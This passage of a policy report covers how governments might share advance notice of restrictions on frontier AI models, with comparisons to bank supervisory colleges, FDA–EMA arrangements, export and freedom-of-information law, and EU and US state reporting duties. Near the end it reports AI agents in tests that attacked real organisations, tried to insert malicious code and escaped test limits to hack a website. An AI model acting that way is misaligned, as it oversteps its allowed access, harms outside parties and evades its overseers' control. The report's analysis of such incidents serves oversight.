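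The channel between governments looks best for restrictions because it is the only one that includes the people who decide on them. It could begin with the United States and Britain and add other countries using the same form. The developer's copy would serve as a backup, and a bulletin could follow when the restriction takes effect. Releases are simpler because the developer can notify each institute directly and copy in its home government.

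### How bank supervisors share bad news

Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem for half a century. In 1974 the German authorities closed Herstatt Bank at the end of the German business day, while banks in New York were still settling their trades with it. The authorities had apparently not warned regulators abroad, and trading between dollars and Deutschmarks almost stopped for more than a month. Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision later that year.

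Large international banks now have "supervisory colleges", which are standing relationships between the home supervisor, who oversees the whole bank, and host supervisors, who oversee its operations in their own countries. Members use calls and secure websites as well as meetings. The Basel Committee's guidance, *Supervisory colleges* (2026), describes a common two-tier form. A core college, sometimes of only two supervisors, shares detailed information, and a wider "universal" college gets more general material.

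In banking, the home supervisor chooses the members of a supervisory college. It should be open about its criteria and, if asked, explain to excluded supervisors why it left them out. The guidance warns that members of a larger college may share less information. It also suggests that members tell each other about regulatory action that could significantly affect the bank, which is the closest banking equivalent to notice of a restriction on a model. The home supervisor should promptly tell other host supervisors about any core college decision that affects them.

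The failure of Credit Suisse in March 2023 seriously tested colleges. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had brought foreign authorities into its crisis planning the previous October, through the core college and a separate crisis management group. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), it invited two more American regulators in November. One of them, the Securities and Exchange Commission, took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the group's existing agreements. On Saturday 18 March, members received near-final drafts of the legal documents for a forced restructuring. The next day, the Swiss authorities instead chose a takeover by UBS, an option FINMA had also presented to the group.

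Authorities outside the group had a harder time. Some Asian authorities wanted to know what the Swiss were doing before markets opened in Asia, several hours ahead of Switzerland's, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Report on the 2023 banking turmoil*. FINMA had spoken to members of an Asia-Pacific college before the announcement, but the Financial Stability Board still concluded that home authorities should talk to countries beyond the core group, and do so early with those whose markets open first. The takeover wiped out one class of Credit Suisse bonds, and the Bank of England, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the EU's bank resolution authority then had to reassure investors about similar bonds elsewhere.

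Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in the same month, left supervisors much less time. Its British subsidiary lost about 30% of its deposits in five or six hours on a Friday. Even so, the Bank for International Settlements found that host supervisors of important parts of both banks were generally positive about the flow of information, which suggests that contacts made before a crisis can work even when the crisis lasts only a weekend.

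These reviews probably make the system look slightly better than it is, because they rely heavily on the supervisors who took part. An earlier survey in the Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) found that home supervisors were happier with colleges than host supervisors were. Hosts wanted clearer rules on admission, and most rated their own contribution to crisis discussions as limited or nil. Supervisors also hesitated to answer requests without a clear justification, and a partner institute should expect the same reluctance.

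The AI case is harder in two ways. FINMA had both the information and the power to act, so a college led by FINMA heard from the body that would decide, whereas a college led by CAISI would not. FINMA also needed its partners, because restructuring Credit Suisse depended on foreign authorities recognising Swiss legal orders. The US government can switch off an American model without foreign help, so partners have to give it some other reason to talk to them.

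### Who gets in and what outsiders lose

The Basel guidance offers three tests for sharing confidential information, which transfer quite well to AI:

- **Materiality.** Does the partner have enough at stake? For AI, this could mean hospitals, banks or power companies that rely on the model, or an institute able to test it.
- **Equivalence.** Does the partner's law protect confidential information as well as the sender's law does?
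- **Reliability.** Has the partner kept secrets and answered promptly in the past?

The home government should judge materiality from the partner's perspective as well as its own. A foreign branch can be a tiny part of a global bank's business and still hold a large share of a small country's deposits. Similarly, a country may bring an American developer very little revenue and still run its tax office on that developer's model.

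A two-tier group would suit these differences. Core members would get advance notice and, where possible, the evidence. Wider members would get the basic notice when the measure takes effect, with a telephone number for questions. Britain and Canada are obvious core members because of their testing skill and established ties, and Japan and South Korea have good claims because of their industries.

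The European Union is a more awkward case. The Commission belongs to the Network, but it also regulates developers, and a notice it passed to all 27 member states would reach many officials. The Americans might accept a few named recipients in the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Those recipients could brief member states once the measure had begun.

A country left out of the core group mainly loses time. Its power companies run much the same software as everyone else's but would start installing updates after core members had finished. It also loses any say in what the testers look for, which could matter if a model's safeguards are weaker in Hindi or Swahili than in English. India, which is not in the Network, and Kenya, which is, could both easily end up outside a core group. The home government should at least keep emergency contacts for such countries, as the Basel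 guidance recommends for supervisors outside a bank's crisis group. If a notice concerns a flaw that attackers could soon exploit anywhere, the precautions should go to everyone at once.

### What could be exchanged with China

China is outside the Network, and Jiji Press reported that the San Francisco Declaration was written with China in mind. Giving China advance notice of American controls is therefore not an option. But Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so foreign institutes have good reason to want some contact with China.

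The most useful things to ask a company for are the date it will publish a model's weights and access to the model before then. Moonshot's plan for Kimi K3 left 11 days between launching the model and publishing its weights. An institute that found a serious weakness on the fifth day would have had six days to persuade the company to fix it. With three or four weeks, the institute could run better tests and the company would have more time to respond.

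Notice of a Chinese government restriction would be less urgent than notice of an American one. If Beijing told companies to stop publishing weights, foreign users would keep their existing copies and lose only future versions.

Institutes could also exchange test methods, reports of accidents and warnings that a published model's safeguards have failed. They should not send working attack code or details of unreleased American models. Even warnings require care, because telling a developer exactly where its model fails at hacking could help the developer build one that hacks better. A sensible rule is to share only information that would help a developer make a model safer without making it more capable.

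This exchange should run separately from any allied channel, with different staff if possible. Britain or Singapore could probably manage it more easily than CAISI. But if American officials suspected that their notices were reaching Beijing through Britain, they would stop sending them, and Britain would lose far more than it had gained.

### The American case for testing first

Stan quotes a senior US official who explained the September request to Politico by saying, "Because they're American companies". The official's better reason was the security of American systems, which another official had cited in June.

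Concern about giving foreign testers access to a model is reasonable. A model that finds flaws in government networks is dangerous until somebody fixes them, and foreign testing gives more people access to it. The US government would also take much of the blame if a foreign tester lost control of an American model. Developers have limited staff to help outside testers, so having institutes review a model one after another can reduce the load on those staff.

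The reply that partners find things the Americans miss is unproven, because the published accounts cited here don't compare UK AISI's and CAISI's findings on the same model. UK AISI has caught AI agents taking actions that nobody asked them to take, and it spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards. This shows that the institute is good at its job, but not that CAISI would have missed the same problems.

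The institutes could settle whether CAISI should test alone by testing a model separately and comparing the flaws they find. Suppose CAISI finds 20 flaws and UK AISI finds 15, of which 10 are also on CAISI's list and five are new. CAISI has found two-thirds of UK AISI's flaws, so if the two teams worked independently and all the flaws were equally hard to find, CAISI's 20 would be about two-thirds of the total. The total would then be about 30, including about five flaws that neither team found. If CAISI had found 14 of UK AISI's 15 flaws, UK AISI would have added only one, and the case for letting CAISI test alone would be much stronger.

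Another reply is that allies are exposed to the same attacks. British and American agencies share intelligence and use much of the same software, so an intruder in a British network may find American secrets there. Advanced models can also help defenders. When AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced a task force to protect British government systems, he said that frontier AI had found over 1,000 potential weaknesses in two trial projects (Stan).

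Withholding a model from allies may also protect it less than it seems. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If Irving is right, attackers might get a model before British defenders do. An institute that tests through the developer's servers also creates no new copy of the weights to steal.

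Reciprocity is harder to arrange, because Britain has few frontier models of its own and so can't give Washington much notice in return. It can offer skilled testing, including joint work on Chinese models, and soon perhaps better information about attacks. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to tighten the rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Britain could trade those reports for American ones. Japan and South Korea can also bargain, because they matter to the chip supply chain. But a British threat to withhold help wouldn't be very credible, since Britain would also suffer if it and the United States stopped comparing test results.

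On balance, the American argument justifies a head start of perhaps two weeks on access to some models, but it is a much weaker reason for not telling allies about them. This is because officials can tell an ally that a model exists, that they are testing it first and when they expect to finish, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

### When a notice pays for the sender

A home government gains from sending a notice when the expected benefit is greater than the added probability of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do. Only the added probability matters because some restrictions will leak whether or not officials warn their allies. Politico, for instance, reported the limits on GPT-5.6 a day early.

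In a hypothetical case, the United States is considering giving one partner 48 hours' notice. It estimates a 10% chance that the partner will find or fix something worth $50 million to American networks, so the expected benefit is $5 million. The notice also adds a 2% chance of a leak that would cost $100 million, so the expected cost is $2 million. The expected net benefit is therefore $3 million. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

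| Assumptions | Expected benefit | Expected cost of a leak | Does the notice pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5m | $2m | Yes |
| Leak twice as likely | $5m | $4m | Yes |
| Benefit half as large | $2.5m | $2m | Yes, just |
| Leak costs $1bn | $5m | $20m | No |
| Leak costs $1bn, but the US also counts a $20m saving to the partner | $25m | $20m | Yes |
| Nine partners told; leak costs $100m | $12m | $17m | No |

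The last row shows the argument for a small core group. It is based on the assumption that few of the other eight partners can test models, so together they add only $7 million in benefit while raising the chance of a leak to about 17%.

Whether the notice is worth sending depends mainly on the cost of a leak. Officials could misjudge the other figures by a factor of two and the notice would still be worth sending, but the cost of a leak could be 10 or even 100 times higher in one case than in another. News of a licensing dispute might embarrass a few people, while news of an unpatched flaw in military networks could be disastrous. With a 2% chance of a leak and a $5 million benefit, the notice is worth sending only if a leak would cost less than $250 million.

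It also matters whose benefits the government counts. According to the abstract of *Cross-border banking supervision*, the financial crisis confirmed that supervisors ignore how their decisions affect stability in other countries. A US official who does the same will leave out the partner's $20 million and refuse some notices that would benefit the two countries together. Reciprocity can correct this if the partner gives back something the official does count.

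The sender can also make a leak less costly by putting less in the notice. Suppose a leak would cost $1 billion if the notice described the flaw, but $100 million if it gave only the model, the measure and the start time. The shorter notice helps the partner less, so its benefit to the United States might fall from $5 million to $3 million, which is still more than the $2 million expected cost. The United States can send the technical details once American engineers have fixed the flaw.

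## Keeping shared information lawful and confidential

Even a notice that gives only the model, the measure and the start time may contain information that the sender has no right to share or the recipient cannot keep secret. Most of the rules allow exceptions, but officials need to arrange them in advance because the 90 minutes before an order takes effect is too short.

### Trade secrets and the developer's consent

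A developer's launch date, safeguard designs and unpublished test results may be trade secrets, which are valuable because the company keeps them secret. An American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Testing contracts add further limits. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It also says that evaluators from across the US government may take part, but does not mention foreign institutes.

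Institutes can avoid this problem by getting developers' consent in advance. The testing contract could list what CAISI may pass to named partner institutes without asking again, such as the model's version, the expected month of release and its strongest areas. Anything else would need specific permission. UK AISI would need a similar clause before it could pass a developer's information to Canada or Japan, because it relies on developers to supply models and must avoid surprising them. Consent is not always enough, however. In September a developer was willing to share information, but that was not sufficient while the White House objected.

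Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is a regulator, so the AI Office's lawyers would have to decide whether the provision covers them. If it doesn't, getting the developer's consent may be the only practical way to share confidential information with them.

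Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to authorities. The distinction is useful in negotiations with developers. A company has good reason to fear that rivals will read its safeguard designs, but that fear is a weaker reason to withhold the designs from three named officials with a legal duty of secrecy.

### The confidentiality clause in US export law

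The Export Control Reform Act, one of the legal grounds for the June order, has its own confidentiality clause. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires the Commerce Department to withhold from the public any information submitted or obtained in connection with licences, enforcement or other operations under the Act. Its examples include "license determinations, and information pertaining thereto", so the clause may cover a letter telling one company that it needs a licence, even though the department writes the letter itself.

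The clause does not mention foreign governments, and telling an ally in confidence is different from telling the public. In the opinion *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, Department of Justice lawyers concluded that a similar clause in an earlier export law barred only disclosure to the public, but they were considering disclosure to other federal agencies, not to allies. Some export rules explicitly exclude foreign governments. For example, the rule on the shipment data that exporters file, reproduced by CustomsMobile, forbids giving that data to foreign governments for any purpose.

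All this suggests that the Commerce Department is allowed to tell an ally about an order. But an official with legal doubts and an hour to decide will probably say nothing. The Act lets the Secretary of Commerce release information after finding that doing so is in the national interest, so the Secretary could sign a standing decision that covers the basic fields of a notice and names the governments that may receive it. The decision should also cover the American duty officer, because the clause provides for sharing licensing information case by case with offices that have no enforcement role.

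The clause can also protect what partners send to the US government. It covers information furnished in connection with an "international agreement, treaty, or other obligation", which would exempt it from American freedom-of-information requests. A non-binding memorandum may not qualify, so a partner should get the US government's view in writing before relying on this. The chair or senior minority member of the relevant congressional committee can still obtain the information, and the full committee can vote to disclose it if it finds that secrecy is against the national interest.

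### When test findings need an export licence

Mayer Brown points out that the June order would be the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. American law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. The June letter did not identify that item, so nobody outside the department can be sure how far the control extends.

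A finding that a model is good at breaking into hospital systems reveals little about how to build or run the model, so sharing it probably needs no export licence. Details of the training method, or instructions for removing the safeguards, are more likely to need one. Working attack code may fall under separate controls on hacking tools. American export rules generally don't cover published information, but they can still apply to a confidential notice.

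The simplest remedy is to put an exemption in the restriction. A future letter could list partner institutes, as the second June letter listed approved users of Mythos 5, and allow them both to access the model and to exchange findings. The exemption should cover all of an institute's staff, whatever their nationality. Otherwise, UK AISI might have to stop its French and Indian researchers from reading their colleagues' results.

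Mayer Brown also suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, using an existing temporary category in the export rules. Partners' lawyers could then work out in advance which findings need a licence. The lawyers should also check their own countries' export laws, because a British report on a serious software flaw might need a British licence before it can be sent to Washington.

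### Classified evidence

CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, so some of its findings will be classified from the start. To receive them, a foreign researcher needs a security clearance that the United States recognises, a need to know, and an approved system to read them on. The United States has general security agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea, among others. But these agreements do not give clearances to an institute's staff, many of whom may have come from universities or technology companies.

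Security clearances can take months, so each partner institute should have two or three people cleared before the arrangement starts. If the sender puts the classified evidence in an annex, the receiving institute can start work on the unclassified summary while it finds someone cleared to read the annex.

That colleague may learn something important and be unable to tell the people running the tests. The annex should say what the colleague may ask them to do without giving the reason, for example "test the filter for industrial control systems again". Five Eyes channels will help the British and Canadian institutes, but Japan and South Korea are outside that alliance and would need another route.

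### Freedom-of-information requests

An institute that has promised to keep a partner's information secret can still receive a request for it under its own country's freedom-of-information law. In Britain, section 27(2) of the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential information obtained from another state. The information is confidential for as long as the terms on which Britain obtained it require secrecy, or the circumstances make it reasonable for the other state to expect secrecy.

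*Section 27*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that officials using this exemption do not have to show that disclosure would cause harm. They do have to weigh the public interest, and may withhold the information only if the case for secrecy is stronger. Britain therefore can't promise absolute secrecy, but in ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2017), the commissioner let the Foreign Office use the exemption, together with one for security bodies, to withhold correspondence with the US State Department. The working assumption in *Confidential information obtained from a foreign government or international organisation* is that British officials withhold such information if the other state objects.

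The exemption depends on who supplies the information. "State" includes any organ of a government, so notices from CAISI or the Commerce Department should qualify. Singapore's institute is part of a university and might not, so sending its notices through a ministry would be safer. For information that comes directly from a developer, UK AISI would need another exemption, such as the one for commercial interests. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the commissioner allowed the department, then the institute's parent, to withhold details of ministers' meetings with Amazon, partly under the commercial interests exemption.

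UK AISI's own analysis is not covered either, except where it records what the other state said in confidence. Staff should keep these confidential records in separate, marked paragraphs, because officials may have to release the rest of the document. In another case, the same department had to release a report with redactions, and the ICO (2025) upheld those made for national security.

Officials can also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a notice if answering would reveal confidential information. For example, confirming that a notice arrived on a certain day could reveal that a restriction was coming. If the press reports the restriction first, the notice may still be partly confidential, because it is likely to contain details that the press does not have.

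Every notice should therefore state that the sender is providing it in confidence and until when. In return, the recipient should promise to consult the sender about any request for disclosure and to use every exemption that properly applies. The other partners have different laws, so before receiving a notice, each should explain in writing how far it can protect one.

### News that moves share prices

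News of a restriction could move the share price of a listed developer, such as Microsoft or Google's parent company, Alphabet, or of a company that supplies a developer's computing power. British and EU rules forbid people with inside information from trading on it or passing it on outside the normal course of their work. American insider-trading law also covers federal officials. An official who warns a counterpart under a written arrangement can reasonably say that this is part of the job.

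Each recipient government should keep a list of everyone who has seen the notice and ban them from trading in the affected shares until the news is public. The June letter reached Anthropic after the American stock markets had closed for the weekend, but if allied officials had been given 48 hours' notice, they would have held the information through most of two trading days.

Warnings to operators are harder to handle because power companies and banks have their own shareholders. Telling the operators which updates to install and by when, without naming the developer, is usually enough.

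### How medicines regulators warn each other

Medicines regulators also deal with trade secrets, investor concerns and danger to the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have had confidentiality arrangements since September 2003, and they tell each other about some regulatory actions before these become public.

The drug regulators' system starts with legal authority. An American regulation allows the FDA to share non-public information with foreign regulators, and a separate law allows it to share certain trade secrets. In the European side's 2017 commitment, published by the FDA, the head of the FDA certified that EMA and the European Commission's health directorate had the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. When the FDA sends non-public information, it must say that the information is non-public.

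The European bodies promised to rely in good faith on the exceptions in the EU's access-to-documents law if anyone asked for the information. They may use trade secrets about factory inspections only for civil and administrative regulation. If a court or parliament demands the information, they will tell the FDA promptly, as far as they are allowed, and try to keep the information from the public. They must also report any change in the law that affects their ability to keep these promises.

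The European side may pass information on to an EU national regulator that has its own arrangement with the FDA. Until a regulator has one, EMA can share non-public material with it under an existing agreement, but not trade secrets. The FDA made a matching commitment to the European side, and neither text creates legal obligations.

An implementation plan, first agreed in 2004 and later updated, set routine procedures for the arrangements. The version published by the FDA gives the recipient 24 hours to answer an urgent request, four working days for an expedited one and two weeks for a standard one. Each organisation names a contact who tracks every exchange. The plan also provides for "advance notice, before the release of information into the public domain" of significant sanctions that affect the other side's market, such as suspended licences, seizures and embargoes. On urgent matters,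 the FDA informs EMA and the Commission at the same time.

Some warnings come even earlier. Specialists from FDA and EMA meet in standing groups called clusters, one of which has covered drug safety since 2013. According to FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing*, members of the drug safety cluster give each other notice of anticipated action "prior to decision-making and publication". EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements* says the clusters hold regular virtual meetings. These meetings probably make early warnings easier to give, because specialists can raise a possible measure with people they already know without making it a diplomatic matter.

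The arrangements have lasted more than 20 years, which suggests that neither side has found leaks intolerable. Their survival is weaker evidence that the warnings arrive in time, since the commitments and the plan set out what the agencies should do but don't record how often they do it.

A drafter could copy the clause on advance notice almost word for word, replacing "regulatory sanctions" with orders and requests that limit access to a model. The certification of recipients, the named contacts and the rule on telling two bodies at the same time would also work well here. The reply deadlines would suit follow-up questions about a notice, but 24 hours is too long for the notice itself if a restriction starts that evening.

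The legal authority would be harder to copy. Congress has expressly allowed the FDA to share some trade secrets abroad, but the confidentiality clause in the Export Control Reform Act contains no such permission. Unlike CAISI, the FDA makes many of the decisions it warns about. Drug companies also often apply to sell the same product in both markets, so each regulator already has much of the file, whereas a partner institute may have nothing from the developer.

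### Marking a notice and limiting its use

Under originator control, a recipient has to ask the sender before passing information on. The European Commission's health directorate accepted a version of this rule in FDA's *DG SANCO Europe* (2005) by promising to consult the FDA each time a third party requested the FDA's non-public information. This is manageable for occasional requests from journalists, but too slow when a hospital in Seoul needs a warning while the office in Washington is closed. The sender should therefore approve the most likely onward recipients in advance.

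For everyday markings, the institutes could adopt the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams have used for nearly two decades. FIRST, an international association of such teams, defines the labels in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The last column of the table suggests how to use them for notices.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | A restriction under consideration |
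| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A decided restriction before it starts |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Precautions for power companies and hospitals |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Test methods and general lessons |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public announcement |

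The labels are easy to learn but have no legal force. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says they do not override legal obligations and are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. A red label therefore can't replace the statement that the sender is providing the notice in confidence, or a proper classification marking on secret evidence.

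Some of the definitions could also cause trouble between governments. It is unclear whether a whole government counts as one "organisation", so a notice marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT should name the bodies that may read it. The "clients" of a team with national responsibilities can include everyone it serves, so a plain TLP:AMBER notice could reach every power company in the country. CISA advises an agency that passes on TLP:AMBER information to mark it TLP:AMBER+STRICT so that it goes no further. CISA also tells people to treat spoken information as TLP:CLEAR if the speaker gives no label, so a duty officer who telephones a warning should give the label first.

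Recipients can sometimes act on information without passing it on. CISA's guide allows them to use a document marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT to protect outside organisations, provided they do not share it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could, for example, tell hospitals to install an update by Thursday without mentioning the model that made it urgent.

Where readers need more than that, the sender can prepare separate versions of the notice. For the invented Tern 4 model, testers would get the technical report, operators would get the precautions and the deadline, and the public would get a statement at the start time. Spain's medicines agency has a similar rule for FDA information it needs to share with regional authorities. According to the FDA, the Spanish agency describes the information in general terms, removes anything non-public and shows the FDA the result before sharing it.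 In an emergency, having the sender write every version would be quicker and safer than leaving a tired official to decide which sentences to cut.

The arrangement should also limit what recipients may do with a notice. They could use it to plan tests, protect networks and brief ministers, but not to help a domestic developer compete or to gain an advantage in trade talks. Regulatory use is harder to limit, because the EU AI Office can't be expected to ignore a breach of the law. A fair compromise would bar the Office from using the notice as evidence but let it request the same information from the developer under its own powers.

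Notices need an encrypted system that a duty officer can open from home outside working hours. Classified evidence needs a more secure system, even if it takes longer to access. Both systems should record who opens each file, which discourages casual sharing and makes leaks easier to trace.

### What happens after a leak

The medicines commitment warns that public disclosure could "seriously jeopardize" further cooperation, but it has no scale of penalties. Such a vague threat may encourage a recipient to hide a small mistake. A better agreement would require the recipient to report any leak within 24 hours and would set the consequences in advance. After a careless leak, the sender might leave technical evidence out of its notices for three months. After a deliberate leak, the recipient would remove the person responsible, and the sender could stop giving that government early warnings until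 it had fixed the problem.

The basic notice and the precautions should continue in either case. If they stopped, hospitals and power companies would suffer for an official's mistake.

Individuals who disclose shared information can face penalties under national law. In Britain, a civil servant who discloses another state's confidential information without authority can commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 if the disclosure is damaging. A less obvious risk is that people take confidential information with them when they change jobs. A House of Commons committee asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic after the chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, took a senior role at the company. Institute staff may also move to developers, so their duty of secrecy should continue after they leave, and they should lose access to notices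 as soon as they accept the new job.

### Why testing conditions matter too

A partner can cause harm with a model even if it keeps all shared information confidential. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system used for cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that researchers had run a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm from the incident.

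The researchers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The institute says these choices were common in such tests. But it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and the behaviour went unnoticed for three days.

A confidentiality agreement would not have prevented any of this. A developer or home government that gives an institute a model with its filters off should therefore ask about testing as well as confidentiality. It needs to know whether agents can reach the internet, who monitors them, who can stop a run, and how soon the institute will report an accident. Partners should ask CAISI the same questions, since NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

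UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. It was then able to resume most of its work. So even if Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, the institute would probably have had to leave out the riskiest cyber tests for most of that month. A partner should tell the sender about such a pause, because it affects how much testing a longer lead time will allow.

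The confidentiality rules must also allow warnings. Before publishing its report, UK AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacted others who were affected. Strict originator control might have forced it to get Anthropic's permission first. The arrangement should let an institute immediately warn anyone its tests have put at risk, and inform the developer at the same time.

Institutes should also keep notices and developers' confidential documents off the machines where agents run, because an agent with internet access could send them anywhere.

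## Requiring the information from developers by law

Notices between governments depend on the home government choosing to send them. A legislature can instead require developers to provide the information as a condition of selling their models in its jurisdiction. The EU and several American states have done this, but Britain has not. British MPs and ministers disagreed throughout the autumn of 2026 about whether it should.

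### What developers must tell the EU

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which frontier models far exceed. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies book the computing power for large training runs well ahead, so the notification can be due before training ends and perhaps months before launch. The Commission's AI Office therefore learns that a large model is coming, but the developer does not have to give a release date.

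A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail of the EU AI Act. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the EU market. In some cases they can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. An institute that wants 20 business days to test a model before launch would need the information much earlier.

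The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, require access to a model in order to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, so that the Commission has a contact there.

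These are strong powers, but they depend on the developer putting the model on the EU market. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations only, so it could argue that it had not put the model on the EU market and did not have to report to the AI Office. The early notification may not help with updates either, because the Commission's guidelines treat later versions built on the same original training run as the same model. If Mythos 5.1 was a further development of Mythos 5, Anthropic may not have had to notify the Commission again.

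The Act also does not specifically require developers to report restrictions imposed by a foreign government. In June, Anthropic could have met every deadline above without telling the AI Office about the American order. The AI Office also will not automatically share what it learns with the institutes in London or Seoul, because the Act's confidentiality rules may allow exchanges only with other regulators.

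### What the American laws collect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A notice of a planned release would not cover those risks.

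Developers have 15 days to tell the same office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

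A case from July shows that the duty to report can depend on such definitions. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes how OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. If nobody was hurt, OpenAI's duty to report this in California would depend on whether the agents' behaviour met the state's legal test for deception. The incident seems to fit the EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches better. Onwurah asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether it thought them adequate.

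SB 53 lets California's officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. A foreign institute can read a developer's public report on launch day and, from 2027, the state's annual summary of incidents, which leaves out companies' names. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or American national security, or to comply with federal law.

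New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor's findings could be more useful to a foreign institute than an incident report, because audits also cover developers that have had no accident. But the institute should not assume that New York or Illinois officials may send anything abroad. It should ask each state to identify a law that allows this, and expect California to say it has none.

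On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force announced a demand that developers report security incidents to the federal government. This could give Washington a much fuller picture than any single state has. But the reports would go to the same government that decides on restrictions, and allies would still have to persuade it to share them, because the announcement, as reported, gives foreign institutes no right to the reports.

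In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. Without sending confidential reports abroad, the state could usefully publish the annual summary in enough detail for foreign testers to recognise a type of failure and check for it in their own work.

### Britain's gap and the case for filling it

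Britain has a large testing institute, UK AISI, but no law that requires developers to cooperate with it. The most detailed criticism of this arrangement comes from *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs chaired by Liam Byrne. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when UK AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

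Several of the ten gaps the committee listed concern information, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of safety evidence before release and of statutory powers to access models. The committee also listed the lack of a power to halt a model and inadequate protection for whistleblowers, who may be a government's only way of finding out that a developer has failed to report something.

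In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, also called for a dedicated regulator able to compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It praised UK AISI's technical skill but found AISI disconnected from regulatory action. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) focused on discrimination, privacy and redress, and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. It also objected that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a risk.

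A regulator with the legal power to require information from developers could obtain it even if a developer decided to stop working with UK AISI for commercial reasons. Better diplomacy would not solve that problem, because the US government would have no cause to intervene and Britain could appeal only to the company.

### The government's answer

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected such a law on 6 December. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) collects his remarks to the BBC and other newspapers' reports of them. Reynolds worried that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. The Financial Times reported that he thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive. According to the Guardian, officials also fear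 that UK AISI could lose its early access to American tools because of a new regulator.

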